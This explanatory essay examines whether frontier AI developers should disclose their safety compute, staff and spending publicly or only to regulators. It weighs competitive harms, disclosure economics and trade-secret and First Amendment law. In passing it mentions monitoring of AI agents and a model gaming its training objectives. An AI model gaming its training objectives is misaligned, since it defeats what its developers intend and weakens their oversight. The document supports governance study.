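# Should AI developers report their safety resources to the public or only to regulators?

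## What are safety resources, and who could be told about them?

Safety resources are the money, staff and computing power that a company devotes to making its artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe. They are used for research on alignment (getting a system to act as its makers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and for testing models for dangerous abilities. Wider definitions also include resources for security and monitoring, which protect models against theft and misuse. The safety resources of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, attract the most attention. These companies include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

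Each developer decides how much to put into safety, and people outside the company mostly learn only what it chooses to announce. Developers could regularly report these figures to the public, to a government body bound to secrecy, or to an outside auditor who sees the evidence and publishes only a conclusion. Developers have reason to fear that rivals would study any published figures for hints about their plans. The argument for publication is that people can hold a company accountable only for figures they can see.

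The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Days later the company released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how it divides its compute (computing power). Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's aim to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

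### Money, staff and compute

A developer can state its safety effort in dollars, people or chips, and the same company can seem to commit a lot by one measure and little by another.

Dollars provide a common unit for salaries, rented chips, outside contractors and university grants, and auditors already know how to check them. But a full spending figure includes staff and compute, so adding separate figures for those would count them twice. Spending also depends on prices, so a developer that rents chips at the market rate spends more on the same experiment than one with a large discount. Few spending figures are public. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on a Reuters reading of Anthropic's draft share prospectus, the draft gave no figure for spending on safety research but warned that such research competes with model development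 for compute, money and skilled researchers.

Staff figures can count people, full-time posts or hours of researcher time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and third parties track measures including research and development (R&D) spending and researchers' time, partly because existing data leave unclear whether automation speeds up capabilities more than it speeds up safety. Automation also makes headcounts harder to interpret. According to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Such a company could double its safety work by assigning more agents to it, without hiring anyone, and a headcount would not show the change.

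Measuring compute would capture it, since agents run on chips. The basic unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. Newer chips do much more in an hour than older ones, so a developer with a mixed fleet has to convert its hours to those of one standard chip before adding them up. Anthropic, quoted by Wheatley, calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", and that verifiability is a large part of compute's appeal to people who want figures that a company cannot easily fudge.

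Even a verifiable compute share can be unrepresentative of a developer's safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research often needs less compute than training very large models. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, for example, costs a month's salary but uses hardly any chips. A developer could therefore devote a small share of its compute to safety but a much larger share of its research staff. If one of two identical developers published only its compute share and the other only its headcount, the first would probably look less committed.

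All three measures also depend on someone deciding what counts as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address the same boundary by defining capability work. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, so they need a definition that a company cannot escape by relabelling its projects. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They count doubtful cases as capability work because they would rather misclassify a harmless project than miss real capability work.

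They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is a reasonable shortcut for a cap on capability research, but a poor one for measuring safety effort, because much of the valuable safety work may use little compute.

### Why the denominator matters

Most public statements about safety resources give a percentage, called the safety share, which is safety resources divided by some stated total. Choosing a different total can change the share a great deal even when the safety work stays the same.

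Suppose that a developer devotes 6% of its AI research compute to safety. AI research compute is the part it uses to study and build models, as opposed to the part that serves customers. If research takes two thirds of all the company's compute, then

safety share of all compute = 6% × 2/3 = 4%.

If research takes only a third of the total, 6% of research is 2% of the total. Both figures would be true, but a company concerned with its public image will be tempted to report the larger one.

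*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a hypothetical disclosure with almost exactly these proportions. Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI. The company in their example uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D and 4% for other R&D, by which they mean mainly safety research. Most of the rest serves customers, runs safeguard classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) or sits idle. The paper also shows the same company after a shift of compute away from capabilities. The last column below comes from dividing their figures.

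| Larsen and Dean's imaginary company | Capabilities R&D, share of all compute | Safety R&D, share of all compute | Safety R&D, share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 64% | 4% | 6% |
| After the shift | 19% | 11% | 37% |

Safety compute nearly tripled between the two rows, but its share of research compute grew about sixfold because capability research shrank. A reader who saw only the last column would badly overestimate how much extra safety work the company was doing. The reported share also depends on how the company classifies its safeguard classifiers. In the first case they take 4% of compute, as much as safety research does, so a company could double its reported safety share just by counting them as safety work.

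Without the total, outsiders also cannot convert a percentage into a dollar amount. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. If research took two thirds of that and safety took 6% of the research, safety compute would have cost about $360 million over the six months. If research took one third, it would have cost about $180 million. Both estimates use a safety share from one week in July, after the half-year had ended, and assume that every kind of compute costs the same.

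### What developers have said so far

That 6% is Anthropic's own figure, and the most specific one that a frontier developer has put out. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, Soni reports, and about 12% of the compute behind the research that AI itself carried out. Infobae dates the sample to 13–20 July and gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of what the company counted. (Some of the press garbled the pair: EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% for AI's share of all the research compute, and the Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described both as going to "safety monitoring".)

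Safety work accounts for 12% of the AI-run part of Anthropic's research compute and 6% of the total, so the AI-run part can be at most about half of the total. If it were a quarter, safety would make up about 4% of the human-run research, a third of its share of the AI-run research. Coverage of the release does not give the AI-run part's actual share, so a reader cannot tell how much safety work the 12% represents.

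Anthropic called its figures conservative because it had counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. The logic is the same as in Westover and Sheffield's rule for doubtful cases, and it makes the 6% roughly a lower bound. The gap between that figure and a more generous count depends on how much mixed work there is. If another tenth of research compute served both purposes equally, a company with the opposite rule would report 16% for the same week, so two developers with identical research programmes could publish honest figures that differ by a factor of nearly three.

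Anthropic has given some figures on its safety staff but no total. In an essay of 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the earlier group came mainly from the teams for pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model), reinforcement learning (later training by reward) and inference (running finished models). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes a shift of technical staff to safety, security and alignment during a six-week delay to the company's next model.

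This move appears substantial, and it matters that the first group came from pre-training, because their departure presumably slows capability work as well as helping with safety. But the accounts omit how many people worked on safety before, how many the company employs, and how long the transfers will last. They also group security with alignment. Anthropic is building restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Protecting the weights from theft serves safety, but it always serves the company's commercial interest too, so a strict count of safety staff might exclude many of these engineers.

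OpenAI's statements are harder to compare with Anthropic's. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's estimate of the compute its new monitoring uses. The 20% is measured relative to the work being monitored. If a job needs 100 chip-hours and monitoring adds 20, monitoring accounts for 20 of 120, or about 17% of the total. The estimate also covers the ongoing supervision of models, while Anthropic's 6% concerns research, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety.

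According to press reports, OpenAI's research chief has also said that 5 to 10% of the company's compute moved to safety work. That would be a large shift next to Anthropic's 6% of research compute. But the remark, as reported, describes only a change, so the total share used for safety is unknown, and OpenAI could have started from almost nothing or from a high level. The remark deserves little weight because it is second-hand and there is no stated rule for how the compute was counted.

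The best-known number comes from a pledge OpenAI made in 2023. In the usual account, the company announced a team called Superalignment in July of that year and promised it 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Its two leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved it. Press reports at the time, which relied on unnamed insiders, said the team had never received close to the promised amount of compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, which summarizes a later magazine profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also mentions that the company disbanded safety-focused teams.

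People outside OpenAI could not tell whether it had broken its pledge, largely because of how the pledge was worded. The 20% referred to the company's stock of compute at one moment in 2023. If that stock later grew fivefold, the pledged amount would be only 4% of the new total, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety research shrank to a small part of its activity. The pledge also set no yearly minimum, so a team that got very little in its first year could in principle have got the rest in the fourth. To check whether OpenAI had kept the pledge, an outsider would have needed its total compute for July 2023 and a record of what the team used afterwards, and the announcement did not oblige the company to publish either.

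### The choices in a reporting rule

A rule for such figures has to specify who receives them, how detailed they are, how often and after what delay they are reported, who checks them, and what penalty a company faces for false ones. Anthropic's September release illustrates why even the choices that look clerical matter.

On frequency, Anthropic reported one week, though Soni notes that it intends to publish its measures regularly. A company that selects its own sample week can select a flattering one. Even an honest choice may mislead, because the safety share falls in a week when a large training run occupies most of the chips, even if nobody has stopped doing safety research. A rule that covered every week of a quarter would deal with both problems. Anthropic published its figures on 17 September, a little over eight weeks after the sample ended. A longer delay would reveal less to rivals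 about current plans, but it would also make the figures less useful to anyone who wants to object to those plans while they can still change.

A company could report a single percentage, a breakdown into a handful of uses like Larsen and Dean's, or, in most detail, a project-by-project account. The single percentage reveals the least and is almost impossible to dispute, since nobody outside the company can see which projects it counted as safety. A project-by-project account would let readers check that classification, but would also reveal the company's research programme.

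Anthropic measured the September figures itself. It plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and expects them to monitor such metrics, verify safety practices and report incidents. It would also expect the figures to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace, which is a reason to continue the checks after any first report.

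The penalty for a false statement depends as much on its form as on its content. Investors can sue over a false number in a share prospectus, while the same number in a blog post would damage the company's reputation somewhat if someone found out. Anthropic gave its safety share in a blog post, and its draft prospectus had no figure for safety research spending.

### Four possible recipients

The widest audience is the public. Under full publication, each developer's figure appears under its own name, and journalists, customers, employees, investors and rival companies can all read it on the same day. Anthropic did this in September, setting its own terms and definitions.

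Developers could instead give the figures to a regulator in a confidential filing, a report to a public authority that is barred by law or agreement from publishing it. The recipient could be the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. It could also be a safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. A regulator can ask for far more detail than a company would publish, down to the ledger of projects if it has the staff to read one. But everyone else has to trust the regulator to read the filings carefully and act on what it finds.

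A third audience sees only published totals. An authority or another body collects each company's figures in confidence and releases a combined number, such as the share of all frontier developers' resources that goes to safety. The public learns whether the industry as a whole is putting more into safety, and no company has to disclose its own figures publicly. But because there are so few frontier developers, a total may hide individual figures less well than it appears to, and nobody can use it to praise or blame a particular firm.

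The remaining candidate is an assurer, an outside body that checks a company's claim against evidence and reports its conclusion. The public then gets a short, verified summary of documents it never sees. The summary might state, for example, that a named developer spent at least a certain share of its research compute on safety, under a published definition. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (VCAD), Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors check the reports. He regards the auditors as essential and publication as desirable but less necessary, because he wants to enforce limits on AI research, which only requires the enforcer to know the truth. People who want customers, employees and voters to use the figures to press a company to do more would rank publication above auditing.

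## What could a competitor learn from the figures?

The developers' objection about competition applies mainly to publication, because a public report reaches their rivals too. Even Anthropic, which has proposed transparency rules, wants exceptions. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes that the largest developers publish a document on how they assess and reduce the risks of their models, "subject to reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information". Developers would also publish a system card summarizing each model's tests and safeguards, with redactions only for information that could endanger the public or the model's security. "Sensitive information" is a much wider category, and a company could easily stretch it to cover commercial plans.

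None of the standards in that proposal covers money, staff or compute. Anthropic's share prospectus better shows what the company withholds when it has the choice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the prospectus includes dollar totals for compute and the value of the largest supply contracts. It omits the split between types of chip, any capacity in gigawatts (the electrical power of the data centres), and how the company decides what goes to training, research and customers.

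Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) favour more disclosure about the models that companies use for their own research, but they take the developers' worry seriously. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, they write that details of how much compute goes to such models could reveal a company's research strategy and alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before the model's release.

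The worry is most reasonable for a company that is short of chips. Anthropic's prospectus describes a market in which "customer demand exceeds available compute", so a chip used for research could have earned money from a customer instead. The split between research and customers therefore indicates how much revenue the company will give up for its next model, which rivals would otherwise have to guess. Rivals could also act on this quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so the company can move chips from customers to research without buying more. A rival with a similar pool could respond within weeks, and if it published no figures itself, the first company would learn nothing in return.

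Published figures could harm a company in four separate ways. They could reveal its total capacity, show when it does its training runs, help rivals recruit its staff, or embarrass it.

### Working out the size of the fleet

A safety share on its own reveals nothing about size, since a company with 1,000 research chips and a company with a million can both devote 6% of them to safety. But suppose that a developer adds that its 6% amounts to 30,000 chips. Anyone can then calculate that

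research fleet = 30,000 / 0.06 = 500,000 chips.

Suppose that the company's next report gives the same 30,000 chips for safety but a share of 4%. The research fleet is now 30,000 / 0.04 = 750,000 chips, so rivals can work out that the company added 250,000 chips to its research between the two reports. A large training run may be under way, or the company may be testing newly delivered chips or have moved chips over from serving customers. If usage limits for customers tightened in the same weeks, a rival could reasonably guess that the chips had been moved from serving customers.

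The advantage this gives is smaller than the chip count suggests. In Gan's baseline model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a 50% larger fleet does research about 22% faster. The square root is an assumption, but some diminishing returns seem likely. A rival also couldn't quickly buy enough compute to catch up, since Anthropic links its own recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead.

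Rivals also already know a good deal about some developers' chip fleets. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If that whole sum paid for chips at an average of $2 to $4 an hour each, it would keep roughly 340,000 to 680,000 of them running around the clock. A competitor that rents the same hardware knows the real prices and could narrow that range.

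Some competitors sell Anthropic computing capacity, so they know without estimating how much it has bought from them and when it will arrive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among these suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Another is SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models and has a contract worth up to $120.5 billion, with full delivery expected in December 2026.

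Estimates for other developers are looser. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The top of that range is 50% higher than the bottom, so rivals would learn something new from an exact chip count. They would probably learn even more from a count for the AI labs inside Google or Meta, because the parent companies' accounts cover so much other business.

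The figure for idle compute might help suppliers more than rivals. When Anthropic runs short of compute, it buys extra for short periods, which typically costs more per unit. A seller who knew that a customer had no spare chips could charge it more. The breakdown that Larsen and Dean propose lists idle compute separately, at 7% in their example, and a company could reasonably ask to combine it with another category.

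### Making the inference harder

The obvious protection is to publish shares without levels. Suppose the developer in the example reports only that its safety share fell from 6% to 4%. Its research fleet may have grown to 750,000 chips while safety work still used 30,000, or the fleet may have stayed at 500,000 while the chips used for safety fell to 20,000. Neither rivals nor the public can tell which happened. This is a serious loss for the public, because in the second case the company has cut its safety compute by a third.

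The protection also fails as soon as a reliable total is available elsewhere. Anthropic published a share in September and a dollar total in its prospectus a few weeks later. Because research took about two thirds of that total, outsiders can favour the higher of the two earlier estimates for safety compute, about $360 million. Charnock and colleagues recommend normalized or high-level summaries for the public. If a figure, such as raw chip-hours, can't be summarized without revealing too much, they would send it to regulators, or to third parties under a confidentiality agreement.

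Wide bands allow a company to publish levels with less risk. Suppose a developer reports that it uses 25,000 to 50,000 chips for safety work, and that these make up 5% to 10% of its research fleet. The fleet could then be anything from 250,000 chips (25,000 at 10%) to a million (50,000 at 5%). If the next report gives the same chip band but a share of 2.5% to 5%, the fleet could be anything from 500,000 to two million. The two ranges overlap between 500,000 and a million, so a rival cannot be sure that the fleet has grown, and the share might only have slipped from 5.1% to 4.9%. Bands also hide small cuts in safety work, and a company near the edge of a band can move a few chips to stay within it.

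Longer reporting periods mainly hide timing. Suppose the extra 250,000 chips are used for a six-week training run and then leave the research fleet, while safety work uses 30,000 chips throughout. The safety share would be 4% in a report covering two weeks of the run, 4.9% in one covering a 13-week quarter that includes the whole run, and 5.7% in one covering the full year. A rival would infer a good deal from a sudden drop to 4%, but a fall from 6% one year to 5.7% the next could have many causes.

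Delay also helps hide timing, but it does little to hide capacity, because chips stay in use for years and an old count is still informative. Anthropic's eight-week delay could be too short to hide a long training run. Six months would be safer, and at least one developer already uses that delay. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an openly speculative post on why companies withhold safety work, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If six months is long enough to protect the research itself, it is probably long enough to protect a percentage.

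Larsen and Dean want much more frequent reports, perhaps every two weeks, to catch a company that breaks a limit on capability research. They would publish percentages, which hide a company's total capacity, but percentages published every two weeks would reveal the training run in the example almost at once.

Larsen and Dean would also have each report describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute each one uses. A project that used a tenth of that compute would appear in about 96% of reports if each draw were independent. Within a few months, a rival would know the company's main safety projects and roughly how large each one was. Excluding capability projects limits the damage, but safety research can have commercial value of its own. For example, *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that methods that stop a model from gaming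 its training objectives also make it more useful to customers. The post also cites a 2025 interview study of self-driving car companies, where staff regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and worried that shared crash data would reveal how their systems worked. A competitor could probably use the project descriptions more directly than any other part of a report.

Charnock and colleagues raise a further problem with timing, which affects more people than the company that publishes. If a report shows a large shift of compute towards internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own research. But if the reports showed capability research shrinking everywhere, developers that are racing because they fear one another would have less reason to race. Publishing figures frequently therefore looks more attractive during a coordinated slowdown than during a race.

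### Recruitment

Staff figures could help a rival in ways that compute figures could not, because outsiders know less about staffing. For example, when Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

Suppose a developer reports 150 safety researchers, 30,000 safety chips and $150 million in annual safety salaries. A recruiter at another company can work out that the average researcher has 200 chips and earns $1 million a year, and therefore what an offer would have to beat. For a small team, publishing both the payroll and the headcount comes close to publishing individual salaries.

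A list of names would be worse, but researchers who sign papers are already easy to find, so the list would mostly expose people whose work stays inside the company. There may be many of them. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work is not published.

Publishing the share of technical staff who work on safety reveals neither salaries nor names. A company might still lose some recruits to a rival with a higher share, if researchers who care about safety prefer an employer that takes it more seriously. But the rival would have won them by devoting more to safety, and the company could win them back the same way. Publishing the number of chips per researcher has a similar effect. If one developer offers 300 and another 200, the second has a reason to raise its allocation, which most supporters of publication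 would welcome.

### Is embarrassment a competitive harm?

A company that disclosed a low safety share could lose customers, employees and political goodwill, and its rivals would benefit. Such embarrassment is a competitive harm in a loose sense, but so is the disclosure of almost any unwelcome fact about a company, including a poor safety record. A regulator that accepted embarrassment as a reason for secrecy could hardly require companies to disclose anything.

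Whatever trade secret law may require, a more useful test is to imagine that only the company's rivals receive the figure. A figure showing that a training run has begun would still harm the company, because rivals could respond to it. But if the figure shows only that the company devotes 2% of its research compute to safety, rivals can do little with it until customers and journalists find out. The harm to the company then comes from the public's opinion of an accurate figure, which is how publication is supposed to make companies answerable.

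Charnock and colleagues treat exposure of a company's working methods as an intellectual property problem, and the scrutiny that might follow if it admitted to weak human oversight of its models as a public relations problem. They argue that high-level summaries can reduce both harms but cannot prevent a regulator from finding the company's practices worrying. They add, correctly, that companies benefit when outsiders identify a problem before it becomes an incident, though a company probably won't welcome the finding at the time.

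Companies may have both motives at once. *On closed-door AI safety research* recounts that former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times the company had grown cautious about papers that might help competitors or that made its Gemini models look worse than rival products. Outsiders who see only that a paper was not published cannot tell which concern was the reason. If a rule let developers withhold "sensitive" figures without giving a reason, outsiders would have the same difficulty.

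The developers' best reply is that a low figure may embarrass a company that doesn't deserve it. A company whose safety research depends more on staff than on compute, or that counts safety work strictly, could lose customers to a less careful rival with a looser definition, which would be a real competitive harm. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself has acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements. Secrecy would solve this problem, but so would using a common definition and publishing a staff figure next to the compute figure, which would leave the public better informed.

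### What silence reveals

If a developer publishes nothing, people may assume the worst. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality at no cost will generally end up revealing it, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that if disclosure has a cost, such as giving competitors useful information, some sellers will stay silent even though their products are not the worst.

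Suppose five developers have safety shares of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2%. Outsiders know these five figures but not which company each belongs to, so they assume every silent company's share is the average of the unclaimed figures. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume each has a share of 6%. The 10% company can raise that estimate of its own share by 4 points if it publishes, so it does. The remaining four then average 5%, which gives the 8% company a reason to publish, and so on down the list.

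| Company's safety share | Outsiders' estimate if it stays silent | Gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4 points |
| 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| 2% | 2% | none |

Each row assumes that the companies above it have already published. If companies lose nothing by publishing, all but the last will publish, and everyone can then work out the last one's figure.

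Now suppose that publishing harms a company as much as losing 1.5 points of reputation. The top three companies still gain more than that by publishing, but the 4% company does not. It stays silent along with the 2% company, and outsiders judge both at 3%. If the harm rises to 3 points, only the 10% company publishes. The 8% company would gain only as much as it lost, so it stays silent too, even though its safety share is well above the average of all five.

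So a developer's silence does not prove that its figure is low. The developer may have a respectable figure but fear that publishing it would give away its plans. It may never have separated its safety compute from the rest, or it may doubt that anyone would believe an unchecked number. Grossman's and Milgrom's results depend on outsiders knowing that the company has the information and being able to trust what it reports. Neither condition clearly holds for safety resources today.

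The example also shows why bands, delays and the other protections matter. If they reduced what a company loses by publishing from 3 points to 1.5, two more companies would publish without a law requiring it.

If all five companies had a duty to disclose, outsiders could no longer infer anything from silence, and a company would earn credit only for its figure, not for volunteering it. In this example, a duty adds more information when disclosure costs more. If disclosure costs each company 1.5 points, a duty would raise the combined cost from 4.5 points to 7.5, and outsiders would learn only which of the two silent companies has 4% and which has 2%. If it costs 3 points, the combined cost would rise from 3 points to 15, but outsiders would learn the figures of four companies that they could not previously tell apart.

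The example leaves out any effect of disclosure on the companies' behaviour. In it, outsiders' estimates of the five companies add up to 30 points whichever companies publish, so disclosure can raise some estimates only by lowering others. A duty to disclose is worth imposing only if the figures change what companies, customers or governments do.

### How much Anthropic's example proves

Anthropic's decision to publish its 6% share is the best available evidence on how much disclosure harms a developer. The company knew that rivals would read the figure, and it presumably also knew that its prospectus would soon let them convert the share into dollars. It published anyway and plans to keep doing so. For this developer, the harm from releasing a single percentage eight weeks late was evidently tolerable. Anthropic similarly called transparency potentially "low-cost, high-impact" in its response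 to a draft report from a California working group on AI, and expected it to draw companies into "positive-sum competitions". However, that response concerned security and safety testing and did not discuss resource figures.

The same release is no evidence that publishing other kinds of figures would be harmless. It did not include the number of chips used for safety, a list of staff or descriptions of individual projects, which would reveal the size of the developer's fleet, help recruiters and expose its research plans. These omissions are consistent with a real fear of competition, though the developer may have had other reasons.

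We also learn little from one company's decision to publish about how much publishing would harm the others. In the five-company example, the company that publishes first is the one with the most to gain. Anthropic markets itself on safety and was arguing for an industry-wide slowdown that same month, so it had more to gain than most. A developer with a 2% share would gain nothing from publishing, even if its rivals could not use the number, and outsiders could not distinguish its refusal from that of a company with a valuable secret.

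## Does the law protect the figures from publication?

A legislature could order a developer to publish its safety figures, or an agency that received them in confidence could later have to hand them to a journalist or a rival. Companies usually begin their defence against either kind of disclosure by calling the figures trade secrets.

### Are the figures trade secrets?

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers nearly any business information, including financial information, that meets two conditions. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. EU Directive 2016/943 similarly requires that the information not be generally known or readily accessible in the relevant trade, that it have commercial value because it is secret,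 and that its holder have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A single safety share probably has too little value to rivals to qualify for legal protection. The case for protection is stronger for frequent reports or for a share combined with a chip count, which could reveal a training run or the size of the fleet. Anthropic can no longer claim protection for the 6% it published for July 2026, but it could still do so for a later figure that it had not released.

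A developer has a better claim to protection for its safety budget, because courts often protect cost and price data that would help a competitor underbid the owner. Publishing only the total spent on safety research would not help a competitor do that, but a detailed budget could show what the developer pays for its chips and contractors.

A developer's claim to legal protection is weakest for its headcount. Rivals can count many safety researchers from their papers and professional profiles, so the developer would struggle to show that the number is hard to find out. It could make a better case for protecting a list that matched each researcher to a salary and a project.

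The preamble to the EU directive describes commercial value more broadly than the US act does. Information has commercial value under the preamble if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. A developer could therefore argue that keeping a low safety share secret has commercial value because publishing it would drive customers away. But a court might well be reluctant to protect a figure merely because it is embarrassing.

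Even when a figure meets these definitions, the law mainly protects it against theft and leaks. The US act does not prohibit lawful activity by federal or state governments. The EU directive leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

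An EU duty to publish safety figures would still have to respect the rights to property and to conduct a business in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Courts would ask whether the duty was proportionate to its purpose. A duty to publish a yearly percentage would be easier to defend than a duty to publish a list of research projects, especially if filing the list confidentially would serve the same purpose.

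### Would forced publication be a taking?

US developers can also rely on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute promised confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978 was not a taking, because Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose them and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell its products.

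A law that covered only future safety figures would resemble the rules after 1978, because developers would know about the duty when they produced each figure. Their best reply is that they need no licence to sell a model, so they would get nothing in return. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it refused to treat ordinary raisin sales as a special government benefit. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston had already struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public. But a rival could use a cigarette recipe to copy the brand, and would gain much less from knowing a developer's safety share. The usual remedy for a taking is money, and a developer would find it hard to show that releasing one percentage had cost it much.

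The nearest AI case concerns training data. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets since January 2026. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued just before the law took effect. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

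In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's argument too abstract because it had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to explain why it cannot do the same. A developer that challenged a duty to publish its safety share would face the same difficulty, because Anthropic has disclosed its figure voluntarily.

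xAI has a better argument about the past. AB 2013 also covers systems that developers released before the legislature passed it, when they had no warning that they would have to describe their data. A law on safety resources could avoid this problem by starting with the next reporting period.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

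### Would it be compelled speech?

xAI also argued that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. How closely a court examines a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech involved.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised no-win, no-fee services to disclose that clients might still owe costs. Under that test, a state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. For other commercial speech, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.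 Outside commercial speech, they generally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

Two later cases limit what counts as a plain fact. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that California probably could not make licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion post notices about state-funded abortions, because the notices did not concern the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered California's requirement that large social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how many posts they flagged under each one. The court held that these requirements probably compelled companies to express opinions on contested subjects. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

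Judge Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help consumers choose between AI models. He leaned towards intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* test. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he was unconvinced by the claim that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since later evidence could show that the summaries are of limited use or that the law requires more than necessary.

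A newer ruling on greenhouse gas emissions is more helpful for safety figures, because it concerns numbers about a company's own operations. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit considered two California climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own sources and the energy they buy. The court held that the Constitution probably bars the state from requiring companies to report the emissions of suppliers, customers and other third parties, or to publish an assessment of climate-related financial risks, which it saw as a matter of prediction and opinion.

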